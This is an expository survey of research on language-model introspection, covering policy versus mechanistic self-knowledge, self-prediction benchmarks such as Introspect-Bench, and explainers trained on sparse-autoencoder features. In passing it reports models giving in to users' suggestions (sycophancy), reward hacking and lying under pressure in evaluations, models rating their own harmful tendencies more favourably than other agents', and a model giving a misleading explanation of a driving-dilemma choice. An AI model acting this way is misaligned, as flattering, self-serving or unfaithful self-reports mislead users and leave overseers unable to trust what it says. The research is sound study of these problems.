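# Mechanistic and policy-level introspection: when self-knowledge requires access to a model's parameters

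## Outputs, activations, weights and the two kinds of introspection

In research on language models, introspection is a model's capacity to give correct information about itself. The information may concern the text the model will produce or the computation that produces it. Suppose a user types a request and, before the model replies, asks it what the second word of its answer will be and which internal feature will produce that word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as "fruit" or "past tense", and has a causal effect on how that concept shows up in the output. Anyone can check the first answer by reading the model's reply, but checking the second requires examining the model's internal computation.

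In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) call success at the first sort of question "policy introspection" and success at the second "mechanistic introspection". Li (2024) makes nearly the same distinction in *Introspective Interpretability*. Li's behavioural self-descriptions concern observable outputs: the exact words a model generates, patterns across many replies, or how replies shift when the input changes. Mechanistic self-descriptions concern features, parameters and circuits (sub-networks whose parts together carry out a computation). Researchers who study models from outside divide their work the same way, into collecting pairs of inputs and outputs and examining what happens in between.

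### From text to a next word

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

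Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and only in one direction: the tenth position can draw on the first ten, never on the eleventh. A multilayer perceptron, which is a small network of its own, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the state after layer ℓ is

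h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the state once attention has added its share. The numbers in these vectors, along with the other intermediate results, are the activations. After the last layer a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One trip from text to probabilities is a forward pass, and a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred of them.

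The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the attention and perceptron steps that determine what those steps do. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and request. Researchers write the whole collection as θ. The model computes new activations for each input, so the same weights produce different activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

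A model's weights act on the input but are not part of it. A standard perceptron computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of weights, and σ is a simple function such as the one that turns negative numbers into zero. The perceptron takes in the vector h and outputs another vector, and nothing in the procedure copies the entries of W₁ into either. For example, multiplying an activation of 2 by a weight of 3 gives 6. The next step receives the 6, but an activation of 1 and a weight of 6 would have produced the same number. Later layers could recover the weight by dividing 6 by 2 if they had both numbers, but a trained network won't necessarily do this.

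A program can open its own source file, but a model answering a question about its weights cannot look them up. As Lincroft and colleagues put it, each run has available only the trained weights and the text in the prompt, and the weights are "available" only in the sense that they are used to compute the output.

Activations are more accessible. Attention at a later position can draw on the state at earlier ones, so when a question follows a passage, the model can use information about how it processed the passage while it processes the question. However, layer 30 at the later position can use only what the earlier positions held after layer 29. Anything the earlier positions computed from layer 30 upwards can only feed into higher layers. The architecture therefore allows a model to use its earlier activations in a report about them, but experiments are needed to determine whether any model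 does so.

A model's policy, π, consists of the next-token probabilities that its forward pass produces for every possible input text. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents choosing actions. The notation π(a | s) means the probability of the next token, a (the action), given the text so far, s (the state). Appending a to s gives the next state. The weights completely determine the policy, which contains only the probabilities and no record of how the model computed them.

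### The definitions

Let f be any operator, meaning any rule that takes some facts about the model and returns an answer. Naphade and colleagues call a model f-introspective if it can directly compute, with high accuracy,

f(π(a | s), s).

It is (f, θ)-introspective if it can compute, with high accuracy,

f(θ, π(a | s), s).

The first is policy introspection and the second is mechanistic introspection, and they differ in notation only by the θ. Since a function may ignore one of its arguments, the paper treats policy introspection as a subset of mechanistic introspection. Under both definitions, a model is introspective only with respect to a particular f. For example, a model might predict its second word well and its tenth badly, which would make it introspective for one f and not the other. The definitions also set no threshold for "high accuracy", so each experiment has to set its own.

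The paper's own example of an f is the function that returns the second word of an answer. Suppose the request is "Name a fruit that grows in Spain", and the model, running at temperature zero, would normally reply "Oranges grow around Valencia". At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so there is one definite reply to predict. Here f returns "grow". The test prompt combines the request with an instruction to predict the second word of the normal answer and output only that word. A model that is introspective for this f outputs "grow".

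This is harder than it looks, for two reasons. The model normally produces "grow" in a forward pass whose input already includes "Oranges", but it has to predict the word without "Oranges" in its input, because the first word it writes must be the answer. The prompt also contains an instruction that the original request did not, and the model must predict what its policy would do without that instruction.

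Naphade and colleagues forbid the model to reason in writing before it answers. Otherwise it could write out its reply, "Oranges grow around Valencia", and copy the second word. The answer would be correct, but a stranger could get it by reading the same sentence, so it wouldn't require self-knowledge. Written reasoning might well improve a model's introspection, but the researchers leave that possibility to later work. The ban applies only to written reasoning, so a model that somehow worked through its reply within the layers of a single pass, without outputting any of it, would still satisfy the definition.

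Other choices of f reach further than one word. For a property g of text, such as how toxic it is, the paper defines short-term policy introspection as computing

E[g(s, a₁, …, a_K)],

the average value of g over the next K tokens when the tokens come from the policy. Long-term policy introspection lets K grow very large, for properties that only emerge over a long stretch, such as a gradual change of persona. Inverse policy introspection runs the other way. Given an output τ, the model must find the hidden input z that makes τ most probable, which is the z that maximises π(τ | z, s). All of these are questions about π, and one could answer any of them, given enough patience, by running the model many times and keeping count. Introspect-Bench, the paper's set of test tasks, stays within this territory.

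Questions that begin with "why" can be about a model's policy or its mechanism. Li imagines a medical diagnosis model that tends to change its answer to match the user's suggestion, even when the clinical evidence supports a different one. An honest self-description would be that the user's suggestion is influencing the diagnosis. This is a claim about the policy, though it sounds like one about the model's inner workings, because one can test it by changing the suggestion and seeing whether the diagnosis changes to match. Which feature represents the suggestion, and in which layer it affects the diagnosis, are mechanistic questions.

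### Questions about activations and questions about weights

Mechanistic introspection itself covers two rather different abilities. In an appendix, Naphade and colleagues separate them by what goes into the function. For activation introspection it is

f(activations(θ, s), π(a | s)),

and for weight introspection it is

f(θ, π(a | s)).

Activations depend on both the weights and the current text, hence activations(θ, s). One question about activations is "Is the concept of France active in you while you read this sentence?" The answer may be yes for one sentence and no for the next. The question about which feature will produce the second word is also about activations, because a different request would activate different features. Ferrara (2026) provides a more systematic set of questions in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. After altering something inside a model during a run, Ferrara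 asks whether the computation changed, how sure the model is of that, where the change was, what kind of thing changed and what the change removed.

Weight introspection concerns how the weights shape computation whatever the input. An example is the question "Which of your layers matters most for arithmetic, whatever sum a user types in?" The paper's own examples are identifying a model's dominant mechanisms and predicting how sensitive it is to perturbation. The formula is a little looser than the idea, since π(a | s) still includes a particular text s, but the human parallels make the intention clear enough. Activation introspection is like feeling that you know a name before you can recall it, while weight introspection is like knowing that you are generally bad at names.

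The difference matters because later parts of a forward pass can draw on earlier activations, so the model may have access to the information it needs to answer a question about them. It has no such access to facts about its weights, unless training happened to leave some trace of those facts in the activations.

### Reading and changing a model from outside

To know whether a mechanistic report is right, researchers need some independent hold on the facts. A few techniques recur throughout this literature.

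A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads information out of activations. A researcher runs the model on many texts with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, and records the activations h at some layer. The researcher then fits a list of coefficients w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. Showing that the model also uses the information requires an intervention, as Barez and colleagues point out.

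A steering vector is one such intervention. To make one, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, say polite ones and rude ones, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract the rude average from the polite one to get a vector v. During a later run, the researcher adds some multiple of v to the activations at that layer, replacing h with h + αv, and the output typically shifts towards politeness. Ferrara stresses that this alters behaviour without updating the parameters. The researcher therefore knows exactly what changed, and that it changed only in the activations for that run. The meaning of the change is less certain, because a single vector can disturb several features at once.

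Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. The weight difference is the change this makes to the parameters, θ after minus θ before. Researchers often freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The most common design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter needs 65,536 numbers. Adapters are convenient for research on self-report because researchers choose what the added weights should make the model do and can later remove those weights.

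### Self-explanation without self-observation

A fluent answer to a question about oneself is weak evidence of having observed anything. In a classic demonstration with people, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by applying a theory, often a widely shared one, about what would plausibly cause it, rather than by consulting a memory of the process. For stockings, the plausible causes are knit, weave and sheerness. If so, outsiders should be able to explain the choice equally well, and an experiment by Nisbett and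 Nancy Bellows suggested that they can. Subjects read a job applicant's file, judged her in four respects and reported how much each of several facts, such as her good looks or a spilled cup of coffee, had affected each judgment. Observers who had never seen the file guessed at the same influences, and their answers correlated with the subjects' at between 0.77 and 0.99. For judgments of intelligence, where common opinion about what matters was correct, the subjects' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For the other three judgments, the subjects' reports correlated with the real effects at only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

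Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed. Nisbett and Wilson themselves admit limits to their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the shoppers were wrong about the causes of their decision, whereas the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding. The objection has some merit. Whether the order of the stockings affects the choice is a question about how output varies with input, which for models would be a policy-level question. Getting it wrong doesn't settle what people can observe of the process itself. Still, the objection doesn't undermine the narrower lesson that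 a self-explanation can be plausible, and even correct, when the speaker has applied a common theory to the case.

Language models have plenty of material for such theories. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their training data include demonstrations of introspection, so a model may make up claims about its mental states without examining them. Asked which feature will produce the word "Oranges", a model could answer "one for citrus fruit" from general knowledge of how such systems work, and it might be right. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore requires a self-report both to match the facts and to arise from the process it describes. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed a test that needs no access to that process. Under their test, a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate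 than what observers produce from a general description of the stimulus and the response.

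## The view that predicting one's own behaviour is already self-knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson's test can be applied to language models with little change. A researcher asks a model what it would do in some situation, asks an outside observer what the model would do, and compares how often each is right. Some researchers hold that a model knows something about itself if it predicts its own behaviour more accurately than the observer does, even if it can report nothing about its weights or activations.

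Users and overseers mostly care about what a model will do, such as whether it will give in when a user pushes back or misuse a tool. Which layer carries the decision matters to them only if it changes the outcome. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioural evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long interactions with tools and several parties are expensive to construct. A model that could reliably tell its developers what it would do would fill part of that gap.

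Claims about behaviour are also easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can run it. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of questions with known answers and use them to train models as well as to score them. If a model predicts itself better than an observer who has studied a large sample of its behaviour, the model must be using information that the observer lacks.

However, when running a model can answer a question about its behaviour, nobody needs the model's prediction. The practical hope is that a model that learns to answer such questions will also answer well when checking is impractical or impossible, but this needs separate evidence.

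### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues turned the argument into an experiment. They define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data alone. Model M1 knows a fact by introspection if M1 reports it correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data, does not. By this standard, "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is probably not introspective, since the developer likely put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might be introspective, unless the training data contained many corrections of M1's answers, because M2 could then draw the same conclusion.

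In the experiments, a model has to predict a property of the answer it would give to a prompt. For example, it has to say what the second character of its response would be if asked to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". In other tests, it has to predict whether the next number it gives in a sequence would be odd or even, or whether it would choose the option that seeks more wealth. The researchers ask for a property because a model could reproduce the whole answer by ignoring the hypothetical wording. As in the tests by Naphade and colleagues, the model is not allowed to reason in writing first.

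Without special training, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They took the examples from six datasets and tested the models on six others, but asked about the same properties in both. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions might be tested on predicting the second character of the next animal it would name in a list. GPT-4o's accuracy on the unseen datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

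The comparison used a second model trained on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage cannot come from one model being more capable. More data did not close the gap. In a separate scaling test, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama improved little after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

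The self-trained models could also predict roughly how likely their answers were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated prediction would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, with no probabilities, but on an animal task self-training still reduced the mean absolute deviation between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7. Cross-training reduced it only to 21.3.

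To test whether M1 had only memorised facts about its own habits, Binder and colleagues took the self-trained GPT-4o and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These included no questions about hypothetical behaviour, but they changed how the model answered other prompts. On unseen prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on memorised facts, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often. Accuracy was low, but the predictions favoured the new behaviour, as the introspective account requires.

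Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. They could learn to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. It scored 74.5%, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, scored 76.5%. Training models to predict themselves also did not consistently improve their results on broader tests of self-knowledge.

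### Self-prediction as silent simulation

A sceptic can accept all these numbers but deny that they show self-knowledge. Perhaps fine-tuning merely teaches the model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked", so that it treats "What would be the second letter of your answer to this question?" as "What is the second letter of the answer to this question?" M1 would then work out an answer within its forward pass and extract the letter, much as a model can name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands without first writing "France". On this account, M1 beats M2 because the answer M1 works out is its own, and it can do this without representing itself.

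Binder and colleagues think a model may predict its own behaviour by simulating it, which they call self-simulation, and they don't think this disqualifies the result. There is a fair case for their position. Someone who wonders whether they would pull the lever in the trolley problem may have no better method than to imagine being there, and they can learn something about their values by doing so. Self-simulation yields true information that differs from one model to another. The definition by Naphade and colleagues also allows it, as long as the model writes nothing down. The ability isn't automatic, since the same models mostly failed before fine-tuning.

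Later evidence makes the simulation account more likely. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers by predicting whether they would change if some cue, such as a hint, were removed from the prompt. The training labels described the original model's behaviour, and a penalty kept the model close to that behaviour, but it still drifted slightly. Where the original and current behaviour implied different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's.

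Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one run into another at many combinations of layer and token position. Copies that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The model therefore appears to use much of the same computation to produce its behaviour and to describe it, as one would expect if it works out its answer in order to report on it.

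Self-knowledge by simulation is limited, however, because a simulation has to fit within a forward pass. This would explain why the models in *Looking Inward* failed to predict their own reviews and stories. A person who hates violent films can know that they would pan a slasher film without composing any of the review, because they rely on a summary of their own tastes. The trained models had access to their next short answer but showed no sign of having such a summary. This matters because many of the questions important to overseers are about dispositions that unfold over a long interaction.

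### Introspect-Bench

Introspect-Bench is partly an attempt to test whether models can predict longer stretches of their own output. Naphade and colleagues also don't fine-tune the models, so any ability they find is one the models already have. The benchmark covers the three kinds of policy introspection they define: short-term (about the next few words), long-term (about a long stretch of output) and inverse (about the input behind a given output). It has four tasks and 796 items in total.

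| Task | Kind | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-th word prediction | Short-term | Name the K-th word of its normal answer | 200 |
| Ethical dilemma calibration | Long-term | Predict the probabilities it would assign to two actions after written reasoning | 196 |
| Prompt reconstruction | Inverse | Pick out which of several similar questions produced a given answer | 200 |
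| Heads-Up | Inverse | Write ten clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model must guess it | 200 |

The scores are hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes two of the tasks inconsistently. On K-th word prediction, ten models scored between 38.2% and 60.4%. K ranges from 1 to 10 in the main text, but according to the appendix the researchers evaluated only 1, 2 and 3. Getting more than half right would be remarkable if it required looking ten words ahead, but much less so if many items are about the first word, which the model normally chooses straight after reading the question. For prompt reconstruction, the main text describes a choice between the original question and four paraphrases, so random guessing would score 20%, but the printed prompt has three options, which raises that to 33%. The lowest score was 36.3%, which is well above 20% but only slightly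 above 33%. On Heads-Up, every model scored above 90%, which leaves little room to tell models apart. Good clues would also help any competent guesser, including one that knew nothing about their author.

Naphade and colleagues' main result is that models predicted their own behaviour better, on average, than they predicted one another's (p = 0.0210). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur about once in fifty tries. They describe this as an extension of work by "Kadavath et al. 2024", which they say showed that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than their peers do. That reference has a placeholder where its identifier should be, and the description fits the study by Binder and colleagues, which they also cite.

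Introspect-Bench's comparison is weaker than Binder's in one respect, because its rival models weren't trained on the behaviour they had to predict, whereas Binder's M2 had seen thousands of examples of M1's behaviour. A model that has to guess how an unfamiliar model would answer will probably predict what it would do itself, and it is easy to beat. The result does show that models aren't all giving the same consensus prediction.

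The advantage may also vary across tasks. The paper doesn't explain the row labelled "Self Introspection" in its table of scores. If that row is the average score of models predicting themselves, and the other rows show how well each model predicted the whole group, self-prediction scores about two points higher on the K-th word and six higher on the dilemmas, but about four points lower on prompt reconstruction and one lower on Heads-Up. On that reading, the benchmark gives some evidence of an advantage in forward prediction and none in inverse prediction.

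A fine-tuning experiment gives a clue to where forward prediction could come from. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions to use one of 50 arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answer. They never trained it on questions about itself. They then gave it prompts with questions such as "What will my second word likely be?", restricted the output to the 50 labels, and found that the model had become better at naming the right one. Because the labels were arbitrary, the model could not have predicted them from general knowledge. Naphade and colleagues take this to explain how models come to introspect without being taught. The result also suggests a more modest explanation, that training linked a word to a prompt and the link remained when the prompt appeared inside a question about the future answer.

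### Predicting the outcome of a long deliberation

The ethical dilemmas are the most ambitious part of the benchmark because they require a model to predict the outcome of reasoning it has not carried out. Naphade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of moral conflict, relationship, setting and complication. They then had three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) judge each dilemma five times, and kept the 196 on which the models' average judgments differed by more than a set threshold.

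For each dilemma they collected three probability distributions over actions A and B. The first, p, is the average of what the model concludes after written reasoning, over ten runs. The second, p′, is what it says when told to predict, without reasoning, how its future self will conclude. The third, p*, is its immediate answer to the dilemma. They measured the distance from p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

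KL(p ‖ q) = p_A ln(p_A / q_A) + p_B ln(p_B / q_B),

which is zero when q equals p and grows as q assigns too little probability to what p favours. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned conclusions than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues say that this definitively shows latent access to long-term policy.

That conclusion is too strong, because the prediction prompt differs from the direct one in several ways besides its reference to the self. It also describes the problem as deserving detailed, step-by-step thought, which may itself produce a better or more cautious answer to the dilemma. Caution alone can reduce the divergence. If reasoning leads to a 60–40 split and the immediate answer is 95–5, the divergence is about 0.56. A model that gave 50–50 on every item would get 0.02 on this one without any self-knowledge.

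The proposed mechanism fits this deflationary reading fairly well. The researchers could not examine GPT-5.2's internals, so they studied the open model Qwen3-32B. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts the state at an intermediate layer into token scores as though it were the last layer, and found that the model's leaning towards A or B began to differ between the two prompts at layer 60. At that layer, attention from the final position was more spread out under the prediction prompt. The final position's attention weight on itself was 0.008, compared with 0.059 under the immediate-answer prompt. Putting the spread-out attention pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the shift in the scores, so most of the shift comes from something else.

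Naphade and colleagues call this attention diffusion. They support it by comparing entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is distributed. Their figure shows entropy higher under the prediction prompt, by 0.5326 on average, which means attention is more evenly spread. One sentence in the paper says entropy should be lower, but this is evidently a slip. They conjecture that diffusion stops the model from fixing on particular tokens and leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. On this account, the model thinks better about the dilemma but does not consult its own tendencies.

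Researchers could separate the two readings with a few controls. They could ask GPT-5.2 for the probabilities that a careful adviser would reach after long thought, with no mention of the model, or ask it to predict another model's reasoned conclusion. They could also score a constant 50–50 guess. The cross-model comparison doesn't separate the readings, because it pools the dilemmas with the other tasks. For now, the result shows that changing the prompt brings GPT-5.2's quick answers closer to its considered ones.

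### When the observer is nearly a copy

A different objection is that the observers in these comparisons were too unlike the model they had to predict. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that models resemble one another to different degrees and that every model most resembles itself. If similar models predict each other well, a model will predict itself best even without special access. Evidence of introspection would have to be a self-prediction advantage larger than similarity alone would produce.

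They looked for one in 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some of these were near-twins, which differed only in the random numbers that start off training. The researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed minimally. A model's direct preference is the difference in log probability that it assigns to the two sentences,

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

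A model's stated preference, ΔMeta, comes from the probabilities of its answers to prompts such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with the order of the sentences balanced. If model A can introspect, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than model B's, even when B is almost identical to A.

On the 294 pairs that produced some disagreement among models, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Models that behaved more alike predicted each other somewhat better. Once the analysis accounted for that similarity, a model had no added advantage in predicting itself, and nearly identical models predicted it just as well. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result on Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random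 strings of words.

This exposes a gap in *Looking Inward*. GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, and Binder and colleagues did not try an M2 that was nearly identical to M1. Song and colleagues suggest that this, together with the fine-tuning, may explain why the earlier study found an advantage and theirs did not. Their own test also has a weakness. They asked models which sentence is better English, and a model could properly answer that from what it has read about grammar, without trying to report its own probabilities. They also tested models without self-prediction training, and Binder's models had performed poorly without it too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that larger, closed models might behave differently.

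Researchers still disagree about which observer the model has to outperform. If a near-twin could predict M1 as well as M1 predicts itself, M1's predictions would be just as accurate, and just as useful to a developer who had only M1, but they would no longer be evidence of a source of information that only M1 has. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the middle position that models do model themselves better than they model others, thanks to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't demonstrate an explicit awareness of their processing. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires an advantage over outsiders and finds none in its own tests, but it still counts the result of Binder and colleagues as evidence for one in larger, fine-tuned models.

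### Tests on newer models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, calls the findings on privileged access mixed. The year's experiments support this, and most of the negative results come from questions broader than those in *Looking Inward*.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models on a wide range of natural behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. From many such experiments they built yes-or-no questions about whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about themselves or about each other. On well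 over a thousand new questions for each target, neither self-trained model predicted its own behaviour better than the cross-trained model did.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why another team, using the same two models, found an advantage on the narrower question of whether a planted hint mattered. The effect may be fragile. Or a model may have to learn the general pattern of its target's behaviour before any private information can help, and learning that pattern takes more data when the questions are diverse. The experiment can't rule out the second explanation.

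Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that even frontier models make elementary mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. Adding a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models, when shown the altered prompt, predicted that their answer would not change. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three families of open models, but models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models predicted them. Qwen, for instance, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although self-prediction did have an advantage between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one task.

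Blandfort and Pawar challenge the practical argument most directly. They measured how often models behave in certain ways across nine evaluations, including sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict how these rates vary between conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and its conditions are academic subjects. The models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual rates when they saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

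Blandfort and Pawar then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and the answers predicted the model's behaviour at 0.28. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it at 0.35. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better than smaller models at identifying which tendencies were their own. However, when a high rate would be harmful, models predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Much like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, these models had a shared theory of how agents like them behave, but they also had a bias in their own favour.

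A lack of model-specific behaviour to predict can't explain this result. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to a model ranges from about 0.04, on academic ability, to about 0.97, on rule-following by agents. The long agentic tasks are a hard test, though, because the model sees only the opening situation and must anticipate everything that follows. The main comparison also involved no training in self-prediction. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that behaviour, but the gains did not transfer broadly and the training changed the behaviour itself.

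There is better news for self-knowledge when a model explains an answer it has already given. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 family, to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is

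(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations from outside models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger. An outside model that happens to agree may have decided on other grounds, so the comparison doesn't exclude the similarity objection. It does show that the explanations carry information about how the particular model decides, which the generic predictions collected by Blandfort and Pawar mostly lacked. They can also mislead badly. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

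## The view that models can learn to describe their own mechanisms

The explanations that Mayne and colleagues collected were about decisions, and anyone could test them by changing the input. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li argues that models can also learn to describe the features and circuits that produce their decisions, and that they need fewer examples to do so than an outside model would. One copy of her post is dated 5 February 2024, but the correct date must be February 2026, as given in its citation entry, because she discusses papers from 2025.

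### A definition with three parts

Li defines a model as introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its mechanisms or behaviour. Self-consistency means that the explanations are accurate. *Position* (2026), which urges developers to train models for self-consistency, lists internal mechanisms, behaviours, uncertainty and weights as possible subjects of such explanations.

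Causality means that the explanation and the thing it explains change together. If developers train the medical model to follow its users' suggestions less, its account of how it reaches a diagnosis should change to match. Li also wants the reverse, so that if developers train the model only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it starts to ignore them. This requires more than accuracy, and it would let developers control a model through its self-descriptions. Li concedes in a footnote that some kinds of training may break the mechanism behind the explanations, and that a model can still count as introspective if some of them do.

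A model M1 has privileged access if it explains itself better than another model M2 explains it, when both have the same resources for training and answering and both have access to M1's inputs and outputs. Running itself and describing the result does not give M1 privileged access, because M2 could run M1 too. Unlike Naphade and colleagues, Li would allow some written reasoning, provided that M2 could not reconstruct the explanation from that text alone.

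This definition implies that an introspective method beats any outside method of the same scale, so the empirical question is whether any model meets the definition. Li gives two reasons to expect that models will. First, a model has access to all of its own computations, while an outside explainer has only what researchers pass to it, such as the activations from one layer. Second, a model already uses its internal vectors to process language, whereas an outside explainer must first learn to translate them.

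For both reasons, a model should need fewer labelled examples to learn to explain itself. This would be valuable because the labels come from resource-intensive interpretability experiments and can go out of date as training changes the model. Users could also ask for explanations in an ordinary chat, without special tools. Li doubts that ordinary training alone will produce all of this, especially for questions about where in the network something happens, so she proposes training for it directly.

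### Teaching an explainer what a feature means

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this on three kinds of question. An interpretability tool first finds the answer to a question q about a target model M. The researchers then fine-tune an explainer, which may start as a copy of the target or as a different model, to produce that answer in words. If T(M, q) is the tool's answer, training minimises

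−E[log p(T(M, q) | q)],

the average penalty for giving the tool's answer a low probability. Their hypothesis is that a copy of the target will learn to explain it more accurately than other models will.

The main experiment concerns features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each vector v in the dictionary is a feature, and its strength at a token is the dot product h·v, where h is the target's state at that token. If a feature is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". To score a description, the researchers have a language model read it and predict how strong the feature will be on each token of a text. The description scores higher the better these predictions correlate with the real strengths. The dictionary for each layer of the target, Llama-3.1-8B,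 has about 131,000 features. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database.

To ask about a feature, the researchers give the explainer a question such as "What does ___ mean at layer 12?" and insert the feature's vector, v, at the blank in place of a word's vector. The explainer processes v like any other word and, after fine-tuning, outputs a description. This can work because a vector from layer 12 has the same format as the vectors that enter layer 1. Explainers struggled with features from other components of the network, and Li, Guo and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in location was why. Some explainers from outside the target's immediate family also need a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors into the explainer's format.

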